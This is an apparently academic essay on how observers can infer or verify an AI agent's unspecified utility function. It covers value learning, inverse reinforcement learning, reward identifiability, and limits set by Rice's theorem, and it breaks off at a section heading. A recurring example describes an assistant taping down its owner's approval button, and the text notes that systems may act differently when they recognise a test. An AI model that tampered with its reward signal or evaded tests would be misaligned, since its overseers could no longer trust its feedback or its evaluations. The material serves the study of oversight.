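# Checking an AI agent's inferred utility function, and treating human feedback as fixed data in formal models

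## How an agent can have a utility function that nobody wrote down

A utility function assigns a number to every possible course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. Economists use such functions to describe what a person prefers, and AI theorists use them to state a machine's goal formally. The machine estimates what each available action would lead to and takes the one whose consequences have the highest expected number. Textbooks usually suppose that a designer wrote the function down. Nobody knows how to do that for a goal like "keep the house the way its owner likes it", so researchers have proposed machines that infer the function from human signals such as approvals, corrections and demonstrations. Such a machine has a latent utility function, meaning one that it infers or acquires in training and that nobody specified or can read off directly.

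Because nobody wrote down such an agent's utility function, people must infer it from the agent's behaviour, proofs about its design, or inspection of its internals. The feedback signals reach the agent through a person and some equipment, both of which are part of the world in which the agent acts. Formal models mostly treat these signals as fixed inputs. This is convenient, but it leaves out the candidate goals that are hardest to tell apart, which differ only in how they rate the signal itself.

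### Histories, rewards and utilities

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it has observed. At each step $t$ it sends an action $a_t$ to its environment and receives a percept $e_t$. The interaction history is the sequence so far, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_te_t$. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), a percept consists of an observation and, in some settings, a reward, which is a number that comes from outside the agent. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, usually giving later rewards less weight. The best-known idealisation of reinforcement learning is AIXI, an uncomputable agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers all computable hypotheses about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions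 with the highest expected total reward.

A utility function can depend on more than the reward. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, writes it as $u: H \to [0,1]$, where $H$ is the set of all finite histories, so all of the agent's actions and observations can affect the utility. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) notes that reward maximisation is a special case in which the function uses only the reward in each percept.

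An agent that maximises received reward and one that maximises a utility function over histories can behave differently when they can reach the device that delivers the reward. Suppose a robot's reward is the reading on a meter. If it maximises received reward, forcing the needle works as well as doing the task. A utility function over histories can give a score of zero to any history in which the robot touched the meter. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* calls this the main advantage of utility functions, since it can prevent an agent from deluding itself by manipulating its own reward signal. Nate Soares (2015) notes in a footnote to *The Value Learning Problem* that a sufficiently intelligent reward maximiser behaves as intended only until it gains decisive control over its reward channel.

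Some people doubt that the distinction is fundamental. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of some received scalar signal. Wyeth and Hutter observe that the theorems behind such claims typically assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the future, which is not true of general histories. Even if the hypothesis is right, it only concerns which goals a well-chosen stream of rewards could express. It does not rule out an agent taking control of the reward signal and changing that stream.

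### Dewey's value learner

Soares uses a 2001 proposal of Hibbard's to show why it is hard to write a good utility function over histories. Hibbard proposed training a system to recognise happiness in faces, voices and posture, then building a stronger system to bring about as much recognised happiness as possible. The most efficient plan would be to manufacture vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser, a flaw Hibbard later acknowledged. Banning animatronics does not help much, because the system is still maximising the same count and will move to the nearest route the ban leaves open. Soares suggests the approach engineers took with image recognition, where people can build a system that learns to recognise cats from examples even though nobody can write down a formal criterion for "cat".

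Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave this idea a precise form. His value learner starts with a pool of candidate utility functions and no commitment to any one of them. At step $k$ it chooses

$$a_k^{*}=\arg\max_{a_k}\;\sum_{h}P_1(h\mid h_{<k}\,a_k)\;\sum_{U\in\mathcal{U}}P_2(U\mid h)\,U(h).$$

Here $h_{<k}$ is the history before step $k$, and $a_k$ is the action under consideration. The outer sum runs over every complete history $h$ that could follow, up to some final step. $P_1$ is the probability the agent assigns to $h$, given the history so far and the action $a_k$. $\mathcal{U}$ is the pool of candidate utility functions, and each $U$ in it gives a score $U(h)$ to each complete history. $P_2(U\mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given the evidence in $h$. The inner sum is the average score of $h$ over the pool, weighted by these probabilities.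 The agent multiplies this average by the probability of $h$, adds up the results over all histories, and takes the action with the highest total.

$P_2$ depends on the complete future history, not on what the agent knows today, so Dewey's rule scores each future with the probabilities that the agent would hold in that future. This gives a value learner a reason to seek information about its own goal. Imagine an assistant that thinks its owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking subtracts 0.1. A guess is worth 0.5. If the assistant asks and the owner answers "tea", the candidate utility function that favors tea becomes certain and a cup of tea is worth 1, so asking is worth 0.9. If the assistant scored every future with today's probabilities, either drink would still be worth 0.5 after the answer, and asking would be worth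 only 0.4. Later work recast the same idea as an assistance game, in which a human knows the shared reward function and a machine must learn it while helping.

Once someone has fixed the pool and $P_2$, the inner sum assigns a single number to every history, so it is itself a utility function. A value learner is therefore an ordinary utility maximiser whose function follows from a list of candidates and a rule of evidence that someone wrote, though nobody wrote down the function itself. Dewey claims that his agents can start out ignorant of their utility function, whatever it is, and still learn it, but only if someone first tells them what counts as evidence about it. In practice, designers do this with a prior over the candidates and a human model. The human model specifies how likely each human signal would be if a given candidate were true, so an error in it leads directly to an error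 in the agent's goal.

### Explicit and implicit utility functions

Dewey's agent explicitly represents its uncertainty about values. So do the agents in Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which carry a prior and posterior over a class of utility functions. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah describes the general model, in which the utility function may be learned from data or written by a designer, but must be an explicit part of the system, which then maximises it. An auditor of such a system can at least print out the probabilities, even if the candidate functions are hard to interpret.

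Most of today's AI systems have no explicit utility function. A language model is a network of numerical parameters that training has adjusted until its outputs score well, and no part of it is labelled $U$. It could still be an agent with a goal. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) treated the utility function as an external statement of the designer's problem and called an explicit representation inside the agent "by no means required". The evidence is mixed on whether a trained network behaves as though it had a single utility function.

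A good deal of evidence suggests that AI models have orderly preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between pairs of tasks and then carry out the ones they picked. The models consistently chose shorter versions of tedious jobs and avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) were rarer in more capable models. Many of the models' preferences have no obvious origin in the training objectives, so they are a fair example of preferences that nobody specified.

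Economists who study human choices treat utility as a hidden index and estimate it from what people pick. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every word or symbol it could produce next, and turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this step has exactly the form of the economists' standard model of noisy choice, with the logits in the role of utility. If a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone can therefore read the index directly. The logits are less tidy than a utility function over outcomes, because an option's logit depends on how the prompt presents it. Across twelve models choosing between investments, the rankings were almost perfectly transitive, but moving an option to another place in the menu could change its score, and adding a plainly inferior third option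 could shift the strength of preference between the other two.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports a harder test. It uses statements describing outcomes, each written in seven versions from least to most desirable, and compares every version with the same 30 outside statements. A model with coherent values should choose a statement at least as often each time it improves. On average, only 59.5% of the resulting curves rose without a reversal, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 model configurations. The models could tell which version was better, since they ordered two versions of the same statement correctly 97.3% of the time when comparing them directly. The measure is strict, because one small dip fails a whole curve, and the curves did mostly rise. Still, the larger GPT-5.4 model was less coherent than the smaller one, which appears to conflict with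 the trend that Wang and colleagues report. The two results are compatible if capable models rank unlike things reliably when the differences in value are large but unreliably when they are small.

A utility ranking that predicts an agent's choices well may still not describe a goal the agent works toward. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility rankings to seven models' choices between outcomes, and the rankings predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and similar pieces for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome over that done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a plain exhortation to try hard won 76.8% of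 its comparisons. The rankings described how the models answer questions about outcomes but did not carry over into effort.

The explicit and implicit kinds can also occur in one system. Some developers ask a language model how much a given person would pay for a flight or a hotel room, fit a utility function to the answers, and let an agent maximise it. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports large and persistent inconsistencies in such answers across six models, too large for any single utility function to reproduce the answers faithfully. An agent built this way therefore has an explicit utility function that only approximates the judgments it was fitted to.

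A trained network may therefore have no latent utility function. The explicit value learner is the easier case, but it still presents considerable difficulties.

### The human channel, and a button

Dewey's formula has no symbol for the human. Whatever the person communicates appears somewhere in the history $h$, and $P_2$ contains every assumption about how it got there. The formula also has no separate term for what we can call the human channel, the path by which a human's judgments reach the agent. The channel consists of the person who forms the judgment, the interface through which they express it, and the recorded signal that the agent receives. It can fail at any point. A person can be mistaken or misled, a switch can stick, and someone can overwrite a record.

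Consider a household assistant that can clean a room. Its owner checks the room afterwards and, if it is clean, lights an "approve" button that the assistant can see. The assistant is a value learner with two candidate utility functions. T assigns 1 to a clean room, B assigns 1 to a lit button, and both subtract a penalty for effort. Cleaning has a penalty of 0.1 and achieves both outcomes, because the owner approves. Taping the button down has a penalty of 0.02 and achieves only the lit button. Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant assigns to B, and assume for now that taping the button down does not itself change $p$.

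| Action | Worth if T is right | Worth if B is right | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tape the button | −0.02 | 0.98 | $p - 0.02$ |

The assistant tapes the button when the value of taping, $p - 0.02$, exceeds 0.9, which means $p$ must exceed 0.92. At $p = 0.5$, taping is worth 0.48, so the assistant cleans. At $p = 0.95$, taping is worth 0.93, so it tapes the button. An agent that maximised the light as its reward would correspond to $p = 1$ and would tape the button at the first opportunity.

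The threshold is 1 minus the difference between the two costs, so it falls as the cost of honest work rises. If cleaning cost 0.5, a probability of just over 0.52 on B would be enough. An assistant that is safe with light chores may be unsafe with heavy ones, even though its beliefs about its owner's values are the same.

One would hope that experience drives $p$ down. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of B after a piece of evidence is

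$$p'=\frac{p\,L_B}{p\,L_B+(1-p)\,L_T},$$

where $L_B$ and $L_T$ are the probabilities of that evidence if B or T is right. As long as the button lights exactly when the room is clean, both candidates predict the same thing on every occasion: a lit button after cleaning, a dark one otherwise. Then $L_B = L_T$, the fraction reduces to $p$, and the evidence changes nothing. An assistant that began at 0.3 is still at 0.3 after a thousand clean rooms, and one that began at 0.95 is still at 0.95.

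Even if the owner accidentally leans on the button while the floor is dirty, so that T assigns that evening 0 and B assigns it 1, the light alone does not show which value is correct. $p$ changes only if the human model makes some signal more likely under one candidate than under the other. An owner might complain about a lit button above a dirty floor if T were correct, and say nothing if B were. That complaint would also have to come through the human channel.

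An onlooker would see assistants with $p = 0.05$ and $p = 0.91$ do exactly the same thing every day. An assistant with $p = 0.95$ would also do the same thing, as long as there is no tape in the house.

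## Why behaviour does not determine the utility function

The household assistants that clean every evening but hold quite different beliefs about their owner are one example of a general problem. A hidden quantity is identifiable if the available data fit one hypothesis about it better than any other. Behaviour rarely identifies a utility function in this sense. Longer observation does not help, because the problem remains even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every state of its environment.

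Most of the proofs use Markov decision processes, which are simpler than the histories of the previous section. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability of reaching each next state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. It also has a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for each move and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward. The current state contains everything relevant to the future, so the reward takes the place of the utility function. Utility functions over whole histories form a larger class, so allowing them can only add candidates that fit the same behaviour.

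### Inverse reinforcement learning and the reward of zero

Inverse reinforcement learning turns reinforcement learning around: it starts with a policy and looks for the reward behind it. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, one can write it as a list $R$ with one number per state. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows policy $\pi$, $P_a$ the table when it always takes action $a$, and $I$ the identity matrix. Then $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

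$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\geq\;0.$$

The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the agent's expected discounted total reward from each state when it follows $\pi$. The inequality's first factor compares where $\pi$ leads next with where $a$ leads. The inequality therefore requires that no single departure from $\pi$ leads to a higher expected total. Every $R$ that satisfies it explains the behaviour equally well, and $R=0$ always satisfies it because the left side is then zero. If $R=0$, the agent gains nothing from any outcome, so every policy is optimal.

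Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no number of further experiments can exclude the zero reward, under which an agent is indifferent between all actions. An indifferent agent might happen to behave exactly like an agent with goals, so any method guaranteed to recognise the first would sometimes misjudge the second. An observer can exclude the zero reward only by assuming something about how agents choose between equally good actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assume that an agent takes every optimal action some of the time. An indifferent agent would then try everything, so an agent that never takes a particular action cannot be indifferent.

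In practice, algorithms use an extra criterion to choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including measures of entropy and a close match to the expert on selected features of the behaviour. Such a criterion picks one reward but adds no evidence that it is the agent's own.

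### Potential shaping

One might hope that, apart from zero, the surviving rewards are all minor variants of the true one. Some are. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to every state, changes an agent's behaviour no more than quoting prices in cents changes a shopper's. But Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) describes a much larger family, which researchers call potential shaping:

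$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ can assign any number to each state, except that it must be zero in states where the process ends. On each move the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. For example, it gains $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ on entering $s_1$ and loses $\Phi(s_1)$ one step later, which discounting turns into $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so the two terms cancel. Over a long path only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This depends only on the starting state, so the totals of all policies from that state shift by the same amount.

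A courier robot works in a building with a dock, a hall and an office. The hall lies between the other two, and the robot can also stay put in the dock or the office. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5. The reward $R$ is 1 for every step that ends in the office and 0 otherwise. The hall has a potential of 4, and the other two states have a potential of 0. In the table, a move's total is its reward plus half of the best total available from the next state.

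| Move | $R$ | $R'$ | Total under $R$ | Total under $R'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dock to hall | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hall to dock | 0 | −4 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| Hall to office | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Office, stay | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Office to hall | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Under both rewards, the robot does best to go from the dock to the hall, then to the office, and stay there. Both totals for leaving the hall are 4 lower under $R'$, so the choice between them doesn't change. But the two rewards look very different. $R'$ gives its largest rewards for moves into the hall, so someone who recovered it from the robot's movements might conclude that the robot likes halls, even though it crosses the hall once and never returns.

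Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse. Without more knowledge of the environment, any change to the reward apart from shaping and positive rescaling may alter the optimal policy. Within a single known environment, many other changes leave the optimal policy the same. Suppose $R$ also gave the robot 0.1 for each step it rests at the dock. Resting forever would be worth 0.2 and setting off for the office would be worth 1, so the robot would still set off. If the building had three more stretches of hall, setting off would be worth only 0.125, and the robot would stay at the dock, although with plain $R$ it would still make the trip.

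### What different kinds of data leave open

Besides demonstrating behaviour, people can provide evidence by rating it or comparing two examples of it. Skalse and colleagues model all of these data sources in the same way, as functions that turn a reward into data. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$ for a source $f$, no amount of data from that source can separate the two rewards. They then ask what each source leaves undetermined when the data are unlimited.

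Some of the data comes from an imperfect agent or judge. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's advantage over the alternatives, so it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. A noisy judge uses a similar rule to compare two stretches of behaviour.

| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
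| Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward among the possible results of an action that keep its average |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs from the start | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards for moves that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible moves, the overall scale and, in some environments, everything but the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

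A judge who sometimes makes mistakes reveals how much better one fragment is than another, because close calls produce more errors, whereas an error-free judge reveals only which is better. If the noise follows the Boltzmann rule with its scale parameter set to 1, and the judge prefers a one-step fragment to an empty one 73% of the time, the reward for that step is $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. This calculation depends on the exact shape of the noise and on having enough repetitions to measure the percentage. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and note that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

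Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the learned reward will be used. Most of these sources are good enough for computing an optimal policy for the environment that produced the data, because all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same actions there. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they only rank outcomes, and an agent that faces chance outcomes needs to know how much better one outcome is than another.

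Two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another. Suppose the courier robot can take a lift that opens at the front or the back of the building with equal probability, and its task ends there. One reward function gives 1 at either door. The other gives 3 at the front and −1 at the back, which also averages 1. Taking the stairs is worth 0.5 under both, so the robot takes the lift in either case. Then an engineer rewires the lift so that it opens at the back nine times in ten. The lift is still worth 1 under the first reward function, but under the second it is worth $0.1\times3-0.9\times1=-0.6$, so the robot takes the stairs.

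Skalse and colleagues prove that for all the actions whose outcome probabilities differ between an old environment and a new one, any choice of expected rewards in the new environment is compatible with the old data. Some reward function has exactly those values and still fits the data perfectly. The theorem covers every data source that leaves undetermined how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, as long as the action's expected reward in the old environment stays the same. This includes the behaviour of optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents but not noisy comparisons. The theorem no longer applies if the reward depends only on the current state and the action, and not on the state the action leads to. But an observer who adopts that restriction is assuming that the agent is indifferent to how its actions turn out, apart from what it can earn afterwards.

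### Watching the agent in several environments

An observer can distinguish between rival reward functions by watching the agent in new environments where they predict different behaviour. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps another square $y$ gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever this does not lengthen the route. Both explanations fit the agent's behaviour in the original maze, but the observer can tell which is right by moving the walls. A further maze shows that the agent prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, which gives some information about the relative size of the two rewards.

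An experimenter with complete control over the environment can recover the whole reward function, up to scale and an added constant. Amin and Singh first offer the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and worst states. For each remaining state, the agent can either stay there or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. The experimenter adjusts $\alpha$ until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at $\alpha=0.3$, the state's reward lies 70% of the way from the worst state's reward to the best state's. The experimenter can run these searches for all states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required.

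The method assumes that the agent acts optimally in every test and that its reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. It also assumes that the experimenter sees the agent's full policy and can make any action lead to any state. Amin and Singh consider that much control unrealistic, and also study an experimenter who can only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid. The largest reward in the grid was 10, and the best fit from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

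Varying the discount factor can have the same effect. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, so they try every action with some probability. For one such agent, the observer can pick any value function (a list of the totals the agent expects from each state) and find exactly one reward that fits both the list and the behaviour. For example, three states with two actions each have six unknown rewards. The policy supplies only one independent probability per state, so three numbers remain free, and these are the same three that the potential $\Phi$ varies.

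An agent's behaviour depends on both its immediate reward and the reward it expects later, and observing behaviour under a second discount factor can separate the two. In the courier's building, a robot with discount factor 0.2 would still stay in the office if its reward were $R$. If its reward were $R'$, it would keep stepping into the hall and back, because this is worth about 1.46 and staying is worth 1.25. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can identify the reward up to a constant from two agents that share it but have different discount factors or sufficiently different transition probabilities. The result requires that the two decision problems differ enough to pass an algebraic test, and that the observer know both agents' discount factors and transition probabilities and the size of the randomness bonus. If the problems pass the test only narrowly, small errors in estimating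 the policies become large errors in the reward.

These remedies need more than one environment. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) observe in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that deliberate teaching in an assistance game does not remove the ambiguity within a single environment.

### When the planner is also unknown

So far the agent has turned its reward into actions either perfectly or with noise of a kind the observer knows. People, however, forget, misjudge probabilities, and give in to temptations that they meant to resist. An observer of a person therefore knows neither the person's reward $R$ nor how the person turns it into actions. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second unknown a planner. It is a function $p$ that takes a reward and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's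 skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy $\pi=p(R)$ and wants to infer the pair $(p,R)$.

Their basic theorem has a one-line proof. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, namely the planner that returns this policy whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore excludes no reward at all. Several of the pairs that fit are easy to describe:

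- An indifferent planner returns $\pi$ for every reward, and the reward is zero.
- A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for everything else.
- For any pair $(p,R)$ that fits, the negated planner $-p$ treats every reward as if its sign were reversed, and the reward is $-R$. The two reversals cancel, so $-p(-R)=p(R)=\pi$.

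The negated pair is the most troubling. A chess player who loses may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be very good at losing. A machine that inferred the wrong goal and tried to help her would work against her. Mindermann and Armstrong measure this danger by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one under the true reward. Using an earlier result on corrupted reward signals, they show that for any policy the machine adopts, some reward consistent with the human's behaviour gives that policy at least half of the largest possible regret.

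Observing behaviour in more environments does not necessarily help. The negated planner reverses the sign in every maze, so $(p,R)$ and $(-p,-R)$ make the same predictions in all of them. From Amin and Singh's gambles, the experimenter would learn which states a player moves towards, but not whether those are the states she wants.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Scientists often face this kind of problem, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points. They usually prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. Mindermann and Armstrong examine whether this preference for simplicity works for planners and rewards. They measure the complexity $K$ of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

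Take any pair $(p,R)$ that fits the behaviour, together with its shortest program. Add an instruction that applies $p$ to $R$, which yields $\pi$. Then add another that builds the indifferent planner from $\pi$ and sets the reward to zero. The additions are short, so for some small constant $c$,

$$K(p_\pi,0)\;\leq\;K(p,R)+c,$$

where $p_\pi$ is the indifferent planner. This holds for every pair that fits, including the simplest one, so the indifferent pair is within $c$ of the minimum. A similar construction gives the greedy pair. The negated pair needs only two minus signs, so its complexity is within $c$ of the original's. A preference for simplicity thus favours explanations on which the person wants nothing or never makes a mistake, and it barely distinguishes what she wants from the opposite.

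The argument depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name, so Mindermann and Armstrong restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the added instructions are short, and acknowledge that "reasonable" has no settled definition. Also, $c$ need not be negligible, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so ten bits make a factor of about a thousand. But whether $R$ or $-R$ has the shorter program depends on a convention of the language, which is no evidence about the person.

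They also conjecture, without proof, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because a realistic planner must include how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate pairs over the true one. Even if it is wrong, the true pair is only one of several with close to minimal complexity, so simplicity still does not single it out.

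A normative assumption could single out the right utility function. This is a claim about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that observation alone cannot supply. The assumption that people usually get closer to what they want would exclude the negated chess player. It would not exclude the greedy pair, on which every move she makes is exactly the one she wanted. To exclude that, one might add that people choose worse when they are rushed, although their goals stay the same. If she plays differently under time pressure, some of her rushed moves must then be mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that people must share such assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives and lapses. The familiar Boltzmann noise assumption is also normative, but it is too strong, because it treats systematic biases as random slips.

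### Inferring a person's values and inferring a machine's

A machine that learns from people faces all of these ambiguities, and another about what those people believe. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. De Font-Reaulx is still optimistic, because some values can be inferred from others. Few people have ever had the chance to show that they dislike scorpions in the bedroom, but anyone can infer it from their wish to stay healthy. A machine can extend a few known values to many new cases in the same way. This method assumes that people value things as means to their other ends, so it still needs a normative assumption, though a useful one.

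Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a standard method of learning rewards from comparisons can give a state reward for what a person expects to happen after it. In their three-state example, the agent starts in an ordinary state with reward 0 and has a small chance at each step of reaching an intermediate state with reward −1. From there it can go on to a goal, after which it returns to the ordinary state. If the chance is 1% and the goal's reward is 100, repeating this cycle yields an average of about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the intermediate state is 5 instead of −1, because people are pleased to see the agent get there. Under the learned reward, staying in that state forever yields 5 per step, while repeating the cycle yields about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the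 lowest possible. Potential shaping would have been harmless, because it takes the added reward back when the agent leaves the state and never gives it in full for staying, whereas the faulty reward gives the agent 5 at every step it stays.

These theorems also apply when the agent is a machine and the observer is human. When a person studies an AI system, a failed task may mean that the system lacks the skill or that it lacks the goal. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the preferences fitted to language models predicted the models' choices but not their effort. The models could have had weak goals, or goals that do not govern how hard they work. Knowledge of the training process helps somewhat. Training selects for high scores, so a planner that systematically pursues low scores is unlikely. But many different goals can produce high scores during training, so the observer still does not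 know which of them the system acquired.

Human observers have one large advantage in that they can copy an AI system, restart it, and run it in thousands of artificial environments. This brings them close to Amin and Singh's all-powerful experimenter. The guarantees still require that the system competently pursues the same reward in each environment, and a system that can recognise a test may break the condition that the reward stays the same. An observer may also predict behaviour without identifying the goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on what an agent will do in environments where nobody has observed it, assuming that a model of the world guides its behaviour. Such bounds can help someone who needs to know only that the agent will avoid certain actions, whatever its reasons.

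Some candidate goals differ only in the value they assign to the human channel. Observing the agent in even thousands of environments cannot distinguish these goals unless the channel can fail in some of those environments, as it could in the house with the tape.

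## What proofs, tests and internal inspection can show

The owner can check whether the household assistant would ever tape down its button without waiting to see what it does. She can try to prove that its program never gives that command, ask it questions chosen for the purpose, or inspect its internals. A proof is the most attractive option because it could show what the assistant will do even if she can't tell what it wants. If no input makes the program give the command, she can accept not knowing how much weight the assistant gives to B.

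### Rice's theorem and the single program

The best-known obstacle to such proofs is a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Every program computes a function from inputs to outputs, though it may run forever on some inputs and return nothing. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on that function. Having fewer than a thousand lines is not a semantic property, since two programs of different lengths can compute the same function. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property, such as never outputting the command to tape the button.

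The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program $M$ and input $w$, whether $M$ stops on $w$. Given $M$ and $w$, we can write a program $N$ that ignores its own input, runs $M$ on $w$, and outputs the command to tape the button if $M$ stops. $N$ gives that command exactly when $M$ stops on $w$, so an algorithm that could tell which programs never give the command would solve the halting problem. The construction works for any other non-trivial semantic property if $N$ finishes by running a different program instead of giving the command. That program must have the property if a program that never returns anything lacks it, and lack the property otherwise.

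Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) give a more direct argument in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. If a perfect alignment verifier existed, an engineer could build a model that contains a copy of it, runs that copy on the model's own code, and misbehaves on some input exactly when the verdict is "aligned". The verifier would therefore be wrong about this model whichever verdict it gave.

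Both arguments depend on the words "for every program". A checker can still prove things about one particular program, especially one built to be checked. If the assistant's code contains no instruction that could move its arm towards the button, a careful reader can prove that it never tapes the button, whatever input it receives. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of a sorting algorithm, which people trust because they can prove that it puts every admissible list in order, even though there are infinitely many. Rice's theorem also allows a checking tool that answers "unknown" when a program is too hard for it.

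A proof about an agent's behaviour does not reveal its utility function. In the house described earlier, an assistant that assigns B a probability of 0.05 responds to every input in the same way as one that assigns it 0.91, so the difference between them is not semantic in Rice's sense. A proof also covers only what the program does with its inputs. One can prove that the assistant keeps working until its input indicates an approved room, but whether that input is accurate depends on the owner, the button and the wiring.

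### Designs that always halt

Melo and colleagues argue that developers should build systems for which alignment is decidable. An ordinary feed-forward network always halts because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps. If its input has a fixed length of $L$ bits, a checker can try all $2^L$ inputs and pass each result to a judge function, which returns 1 if the output is acceptable for that input. This makes alignment decidable, but the check is hardly practical. An input of 300 bits, or about 37 letters of plain text, has about $2\times10^{90}$ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

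Knowing that a program always halts is not enough to make questions about its behavior decidable, although Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if it were. Consider a program that takes a number $n$, runs $M$ on $w$ for $n$ steps, and outputs the tape command if $M$ has stopped by then. This program always halts, but deciding whether it outputs the tape command for some $n$ is the halting problem. The question becomes decidable only with a limit on the length of the input, which a fixed cap on the number of steps also provides. Such a cap matters for agents because a language model that repeatedly acts and reads the results may never stop on its own. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state, or a utility function with a time penalty that eventually exceeds any possible reward.

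Melo and colleagues also describe a design that needs no search. The judge checks each output as the network produces it, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the network does. The design therefore depends entirely on the judge, which must be both fast and right. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites work by Ball and colleagues that identifies settings in which filtering outputs is computationally intractable. The judge can also be wrong. For example, one that scores an evening by the light on the button will accept the tape. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty, and that a system which always halts may still be misaligned.

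### What the newer impossibility papers prove

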